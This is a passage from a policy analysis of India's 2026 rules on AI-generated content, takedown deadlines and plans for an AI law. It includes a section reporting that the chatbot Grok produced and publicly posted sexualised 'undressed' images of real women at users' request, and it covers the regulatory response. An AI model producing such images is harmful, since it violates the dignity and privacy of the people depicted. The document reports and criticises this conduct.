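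MeitY published the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. They dropped the 10% minimum and narrowed the definition of synthetic content to audio, images or video that depict a person or event so realistically that people could not tell them from the real thing. MeitY's FAQ, *IT Act & Rules*, lists cropping, noise reduction, subtitles and illustrative teaching materials as exempt. AI-generated text also falls outside the definition, as Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* pointed out, so a chatbot's false written answer needs no label.

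Companies that offer tools for making synthetic content must block some kinds, including child abuse material, sexual images made without consent, forged documents and deceptive portrayals of real people or events. They must label the rest prominently and embed permanent metadata, with an identifier that links the file to the service that produced it. They may not offer users a way to remove the label or the metadata.

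Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) describes further duties for social media platforms with more than 50 lakh (5 million) registered users in India. These platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer before publication, and label any content they confirm is synthetic.

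The ministry shortened the deadlines for every kind of unlawful content, whether or not anyone used AI to make it.

| What the platform receives | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Court order or reasoned government notice to remove content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity, sexual images or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Complaint seeking removal of other prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
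| Other user complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

A large platform that knowingly permits or promotes unlawful synthetic content, or fails to act on it, breaches its due diligence obligations and risks losing safe harbour. Losing safe harbour removes a defence rather than imposing a fine, so a court would still have to find that the content broke some other law and that the platform was responsible for it.

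Platforms had ten days to prepare for the new rules. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published on 26 February, corrected references in those rules that cited the code of criminal procedure instead of the penal code read with it.

### One video from upload to removal

Suppose a man makes a video the day before a state election in which a candidate appears to withdraw. If he uses a commercial online tool, its provider should block the request as a deceptive portrayal of a real person. If the provider's filter misses it, the video should still carry a label and traceable metadata. But he can avoid these safeguards by running an open model on his own computer.

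At 9 a.m. he uploads the video to a large platform and declares that it is not synthetic. The platform has to check, but it finds no metadata and its detector gives an uncertain result, and the video goes up without a label. This is not automatically a breach, because the rules require reasonable and proportionate measures and no detector is perfect.

The candidate complains at 10 a.m. that someone is impersonating her, which gives the platform until noon. At 11 a.m. a senior police officer sends a reasoned notice, which gives it three hours, until 2 p.m. (MeitY uses the same two times in its example.) If the platform misses both deadlines, the candidate can argue in court that it has lost safe harbour and is liable along with the man who made the video.

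If the platform removes the video at noon, it will still have been online for three hours. By then, viewers may have recorded it from their screens, which strips out any metadata, and sent it to WhatsApp groups, where no platform can check it. The rules probably work best against people who use mainstream tools and don't try to hide what they have done. That may cover a lot of harmful content, but a campaign's dirty tricks are harder to stop.

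On 21 April 2026 MeitY proposed a stricter labelling rule. The February rules required "prominent visibility", which a notice in a video's first few seconds could satisfy. The ministry now wanted a "continuous and clearly visible display" throughout the video, and extended the deadline for comments to 7 May, according to ThePrint. A continuous label has the advantage of remaining visible when someone cuts a short clip from a longer video. But the proposed wording could require a film-maker to label an entire two-hour documentary because of one synthetic shot.

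It is unclear whether MeitY adopted or dropped the proposal. In August, Jitin Prasada, Chandrasekhar's successor, was still describing the existing rules in a reply to Parliament, covered in IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). MeitY had not announced a decision by early December.

### Grok's answers and Grok's images

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into X. In March 2025 Indian users found that it would swear back at them in Hindi and give blunt opinions about Modi and his opponents. MeitY officials discussed the answers with X, but the ministry said it had not sent a formal notice. This was milder than its response a year earlier to a more careful answer from Gemini, perhaps because the ministry had learned from the March 2024 advisory. X was also suing the government over its system for ordering content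 removed, and the Karnataka High Court dismissed the case in September 2025.

The dispute left open whether a chatbot is an intermediary. An intermediary handles information on behalf of someone else, whereas Grok writes its own answers. In July 2026 the government told Parliament that the answer depended on the nature and function of each service, according to *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). That position is legally defensible, but it is of little help to a company trying to work out whether it has safe harbour.

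The second, more serious episode began around the new year, when users asked Grok to undress women in photographs and it posted the results publicly on X. On 2 January 2026 Vaishnaw said that social media companies must "take responsibility", and later that day his ministry sent X a notice, according to a press report carried by LexisNexis (2026). The ministry told X to remove the images, punish the users responsible and audit how Grok handled prompts and generated images. X had 72 hours to report back, according to Tech Policy Press. The notice relied on existing law because the February rules did not yet exist.

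Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X told the ministry that it was "in compliance" with Indian law, but a senior official complained, "They have not given us specifics," according to The Hindu's *X tells IT Ministry it is ‘in compliance’ with Indian law* (2026). But within days X had removed content and deleted 600 accounts. Government sources said it had "accepted its mistake" and promised to follow Indian law, according to Storyboard18's *After MeitY notice, X takes down obscene Grok content, deletes 600 accounts*.

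The notice quickly led X to delete users' accounts, but deleting accounts does not stop Grok from producing the same images for other users. In mid-January X restricted Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and Britain's regulator had opened an investigation, so India can claim only part of the credit. The audit has not been made public.

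The February rules require any company that offers an image generator in India to take technical steps to prevent sexual images made without consent, contrary to Musk's view that responsibility lies with the user. This is the best part of the rules, because the company can block a whole class of requests, while a victim can only complain about one picture at a time.

### Censorship and over-removal

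On 20 February, the day the rules took effect, Vaishnaw said he had "not found anyone who has opposed it", as quoted in Lokmat Times' *What is illegal offline is illegal online* (2026). He also said that three countries wanted to model their own frameworks on India's. The same day, Bordoloi (2026) described a free-speech "firestorm" in *The 3-Hour Countdown*. Vaishnaw was talking about watermarks and labels, which few people object to in principle, while the critics were mostly worried about the three-hour deadline.

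Three hours is very little time to find out whether a video is a forgery, satire or real footage that embarrasses an official. A platform that leaves up unlawful material risks losing its safe harbour, but MeitY has confirmed in its FAQs that removing content to comply with the rules, even with automated tools, does not put that protection at risk. A cautious company will therefore delete videos before it has established whether they are unlawful, and people who posted lawful ones will have them taken down.

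MeitY defends the three-hour limit by saying that it applies only to a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised senior officer, not to complaints from the public, and that deepfakes can do serious damage quickly. This defence is persuasive for intimate images, where delay does far more harm than a mistaken removal. It is less persuasive for political speech, because the officer who signs the notice works for a government that may be the target of the video. Senior officials review these notices monthly, which is too late for a post about a vote the next day.

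The Editors Guild of India, the online publishers' association DIGIPUB and the digital-rights group Software Freedom Law Centre have also warned of censorship and over-removal. But much of their criticism concerned not AI labels but the wider amendments that MeitY proposed on 30 March 2026, which included changes on news content. The Guild had earlier helped challenge a 2023 amendment that allowed a government unit to mark online reports about the government as false. The Bombay High Court struck that amendment down in September 2024.

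A provision in the March package that doesn't mention AI may be the most important part for AI companies. It would require intermediaries to comply with MeitY's advisories, clarifications and guidelines or risk legal action. In August an official said the ministry might bring this provision into force separately from the rest, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). The government issues many advisories. In November it sent streaming services and news sites an advisory covering nine areas, including AI-generated content, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026).

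The ministry can write an advisory quickly because it does not have to consult anyone or publish a draft. Skipping these steps matters less when companies are free to disregard the advisory. If the proposed rule had been in force in March 2024, platforms would have been legally required to seek permission for their AI models until MeitY dropped the requirement two weeks later.

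## From relying on existing laws to planning an AI law

India has so far governed AI by adding rules and advisories to an act that Parliament passed in 2000, 22 years before ChatGPT was released. Vaishnaw mostly defended this approach for three years, though he sometimes wavered, but in June 2026 he said the country needed a new law.

### What Vaishnaw said before the turn

In April 2023 Vaishnaw told Parliament in a written reply that the government was not considering a law on AI. By November he was promising to regulate deepfakes, and in 2024 he said he was open to an AI law if there was consensus for one. In October 2025 he said that AI could not be regulated "simply by passing a law". His ministry published its draft labelling rules the same month.

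He made the techno-legal argument more fully at Davos in January 2026. A ban on deepfakes is of little use if nobody can prove that a video is fake, so he wanted detection tools accurate enough for their results to stand up in court. He also wanted tools that reduce bias in models before companies release them.

This is a good argument about enforcement, but it doesn't settle whether to legislate. Even if a detector shows that a video is fake, someone still has to write the legal rules on who compensates the victim and whether the company behind the video generator should have tested it first. Most of India's tools were also still research projects.

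### The case for waiting

Even so, India had serious reasons to hold off on an AI law. Most harmful uses of AI, such as fraud and blackmail, were already crimes. A new law would also have become outdated quickly. After the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. In November 2025, with technical standards still unfinished, the Commission proposed postponing the act's requirements for high-risk systems.

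India also had its own reasons to wait. Its AI companies were mostly small, and a start-up with ten employees needs much the same legal advice on a new law as a company with ten thousand. American companies made most of the advanced models that Indians used, so a badly designed law could have burdened the local firms that Vaishnaw was subsidising and done little about the systems that worried people most. By waiting, India could also copy what worked elsewhere.

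In all of this, though, the existing laws had to be good enough in the meantime.

### What the existing laws cover

MeitY told the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that the IT Act is technology-neutral, meaning it applies to AI as it does to any other computer system. The act punishes identity theft, cheating by impersonation and publishing obscene material, whatever software the offender used.

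Courts have also extended older law to cover new harms. In August 2026, the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes of a cabinet minister, Nitin Gadkari, according to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, an IAPP column (Nadkarni, 2026). The judges asked why victims of clearly abusive material had to go to court at all. The question is fair, since a minister or a film star can hire lawyers within a day and most people can't. In July, the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI interim relief against OpenAI. It found, at that early stage, that copyright law's fair-dealing exception covered storing ANI's articles for training.

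The IT Act is weakest at preventing harm. If someone uses a chatbot to break into a hospital's computers, the act punishes the intruder, but it does not require the chatbot's developer to have checked beforehand whether the model could help with such an attack.

The second law that MeitY relied on is the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. According to Nadkarni, it takes full effect on 13 May 2027, almost four years after Parliament passed it. A developer that trains a model on personal data will need people's consent or another ground that the act recognises. It will have to tell people what it is collecting and why, keep the data secure, and erase the data once it has served its purpose. If it uses the data to make a decision about someone, it must take care that the data is accurate and complete. The largest data users will also have to carry out audits and impact assessments.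 The maximum penalty is Rs 250 crore (under $30 million).

The act's exemptions are important for AI. The act does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves, which includes much of what developers scrape from the web. It does cover a photo of someone that a friend posted without asking, but scrapers can rarely identify which data people posted themselves. Research is exempt if it meets set standards and nobody uses the data to make decisions about particular people. The government can exempt start-ups from some duties, and can exempt its own agencies from the act altogether on grounds such as security and public order.

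The Home Ministry told the committee that the act requires "transparency in automated decision-making", which overstates what the act requires. People will be able to ask for a summary of their data and what a company does with it, but they will have no right under the act to an explanation of why an algorithm rejected them.

Sector regulators fill some of the gaps, as AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026) and Nadkarni show.

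| Regulator | What it has done on AI | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Board of India | Made regulated firms responsible for the results of any AI they use, bought or built (February 2025) | Binding |
| Reserve Bank of India | Made 26 recommendations on AI in finance (August 2025) | Guidance |
| Reserve Bank of India | Gave banks until 30 June 2026 to report gaps in their defences against frontier-AI cyberattacks | Directive |
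| Reserve Bank of India | Proposed risk-management principles for banks' models, including those from outside suppliers (June 2026) | Draft |
| Competition Commission of India | Asked companies to audit their own AI for anti-competitive effects (March 2026) | Voluntary |
| CERT-In, the cybersecurity agency | Advised organisations to patch critical flaws within hours (May 2026) | Advisory |

Regulating AI sector by sector works where a strong regulator already exists, so finance is fairly well covered. If a stockbroker's AI gives a client bad advice, the broker can't blame the software company. But AI companies also sell to people outside these well-regulated sectors. A job applicant rejected by a screening program has no equivalent regulator to turn to, and neither does a teenager who becomes dependent on a chatbot.

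### The Digital India Act

The government once planned to replace the IT Act. In March 2023 Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister, presented the outline of a Digital India Act that would cover AI among other things. A month later, Vaishnaw told Parliament that no AI law was under consideration. The two positions were compatible, since a general digital law can include AI provisions, but together they gave companies little idea of what to expect.

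MeitY never published a draft bill. Three years later the Home Ministry told the committee that the act was "currently under formulation" and would address emerging AI issues, and the committee hoped that Parliament would pass it soon. Nadkarni suggested that the AI law Vaishnaw now wants might become part of this revision. That would make legal sense because many open questions about AI, such as whether a chatbot counts as an intermediary, concern the IT Act. It would also tie the AI law to a project that has already stalled once.

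### The guidelines of November 2025

In the meantime, MeitY produced guidance. A subcommittee under the government's principal scientific adviser published a report for consultation in January 2025. In July the ministry appointed a drafting committee and told it to draw on existing laws, according to the Press Information Bureau. MeitY released the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025.

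The guidelines have seven principles: trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; systems that are understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. The third is the most revealing because it shows which way to lean when the others leave room for doubt. The recommendations cover six areas: infrastructure, skills, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability and institutions. The guidelines propose no separate AI law for now, though their action plan lists new laws as a long-term possibility if new risks make them necessary.

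The guidelines are not binding, so a company that ignores the accountability principle faces no penalty unless it also breaks a law. They are useful to companies that want to behave well and need to know what the government expects, but much less useful for restraining a company that has decided testing costs too much. Officials can revise the guidelines in weeks.

On 13 April 2026 MeitY set up the AI Governance and Economic Group to coordinate AI policy across ministries. Vaishnaw chairs it and Prasada is vice-chair. The members include the principal scientific adviser, the chief economic adviser and the secretaries of several departments. According to Nadkarni, the group will study AI's effects on jobs, sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", and draw up a ten-year plan for deployment. A separate expert committee of members from universities and industry associations advises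 the group.

Critics noticed that the group has no seat for the Reserve Bank, the securities board, the competition commission, the telecom regulator or the Data Protection Board. India's case against a new law depended heavily on these regulators, who also know most about how AI fails in their own industries. Leaving them out can be defended, because regulators are supposed to be independent and a central banker who sits on a minister's committee may find it harder to disagree with the minister later. But the group could have given them observer seats, which would have kept them informed without making them answerable to Vaishnaw.

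### From the committee's report to the missed deadline

The parliamentary committee presented its report on 30 March 2026, two weeks before MeitY set up the group. It noted that several countries had passed binding laws against the misuse of AI, and urged the government to "explore the possibility of a comprehensive legislation" and consider age limits on some platforms. Singh (2026) pointed out in *Communications and Information Technology Committee calls for comprehensive AI law* that MeitY considered existing rules enough, including the data protection rules and the three-hour deadline for removing deepfakes.

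The recommendation takes up part of one paragraph in a report of more than 200 pages and does not specify what the law should contain. The evidence the committee collected is more persuasive. ThePrint's *India developing lethal autonomous weapon systems, database of citizens’ crime risk* (2026) highlighted a national police database that scores people on their predicted future behaviour. The government can exempt its own agencies from the data protection act, and platform rules do not apply to a police database. Someone with a wrongly high score might never learn of it. An AI law that covers only companies would not address this problem.

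Vaishnaw changed his position in the second week of June. He told the Press Trust of India that the country needed a new law because "the world of AI is very different" from the one in which Parliament passed the IT Act. That was already true in April 2023, and he did not say what had changed his mind.

His ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, gave a fuller explanation in early July. Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, reported him as saying that existing laws had dealt with the first problems that AI raised, but the risks were evolving and India might need a dedicated law. On 9 July 2026, Krishnan said that MeitY would consult different groups and begin drafting. He had told a conference in early 2025 that the government might bring in stronger legislation "if needed", Storyboard18 reported. As recently as December 2025, Nadkarni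 noted, the government had preferred to rely on existing laws as far as possible.

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month that would cover safety, deepfakes, psychological risks, skills and inclusion, according to Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month*. He said that industry would have to take the main responsibility for preventing harm. He also said that legislation alone could not govern AI and that "we have to bring a techno-legal solution", as quoted in Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He had said almost the same thing a year earlier as a reason for caution about a law, but this time he was describing what should accompany one.

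He went further at the NDTV World Summit on 23 October and said that AI's risks now warranted a law and that consultations would begin in the coming weeks, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Five days later, Rediff's *Parliamentary Panel To Tackle Social Media, AI, Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the parliamentary committee would return to AI safety and deepfakes in its 2026–27 session, along with 15 other subjects.

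The deadline passed in early November without the consultation paper. The paper was still unpublished on 6 December, and MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

This would be a better excuse for a late bill than for a late consultation paper. A bill needs fixed definitions, which a new model can make obsolete, but the ministry can use a consultation paper to ask what to do about the latest models. If MeitY waits for the technology to settle, the paper will be delayed for a long time. A short delay to rewrite a paper that had concentrated on deepfakes and neglected cyberattacks would be reasonable, but the ministry would then do well to set a new date.

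### Binding duties and the cost to start-ups

The debate over whether India needs an AI law began before Vaishnaw changed his mind. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) compared the views of government, industry and civil society when the official position was still that India did not need one.

People who want binding duties argue that voluntary ones fail when they are most needed, because a developer racing its competitors has a strong incentive to cut testing short and faces no penalty for doing so. People who worry about start-ups reply that compliance costs fall hardest on small companies, while large foreign ones can absorb them and may even welcome the protection from competition.

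Both are right about different laws. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A standard estimate of training computation is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives about 3.3 × 10^24, or one-thirtieth of California's threshold. All the GPU time that the IndiaAI Mission had sanctioned by July would cover only a few such runs. A similar law in India would therefore probably not apply to any Indian start-up today, so the objection about costs is a weak argument against it.

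The objection is stronger against a law on deepfakes, or on AI in hiring and lending. Small models can make convincing fakes, and small companies build many of the applications, so a size threshold would exempt much of what the law was meant to cover. The duties in such a law therefore have to be cheap to meet. Labelling a file automatically costs very little once the software exists, but an outside audit of every product could bankrupt a young company. India could require audits only for uses that can affect whether someone gets a job or a loan, and let the customer, often a large bank or employer, pay part of the cost.

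Vaishnaw's list for the consultation paper combines deepfakes, psychological harm, dangerous frontier models and skills. The first three require different duties for different companies, and skills hardly need regulation. A single law could have separate tiers for these problems, but MeitY has few people to enforce it and its safety institute is not ready to test frontier models, so the ministry will have to decide which problem to address first.

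The leading developers of frontier models already write safety reports and share some test results with the British and American governments. An easy first step for India would be to require any company that offers such a model to its citizens to give MeitY the same documents and report serious incidents. X's response to the Grok notice suggests that large foreign companies will do a fair amount to stay in the Indian market.
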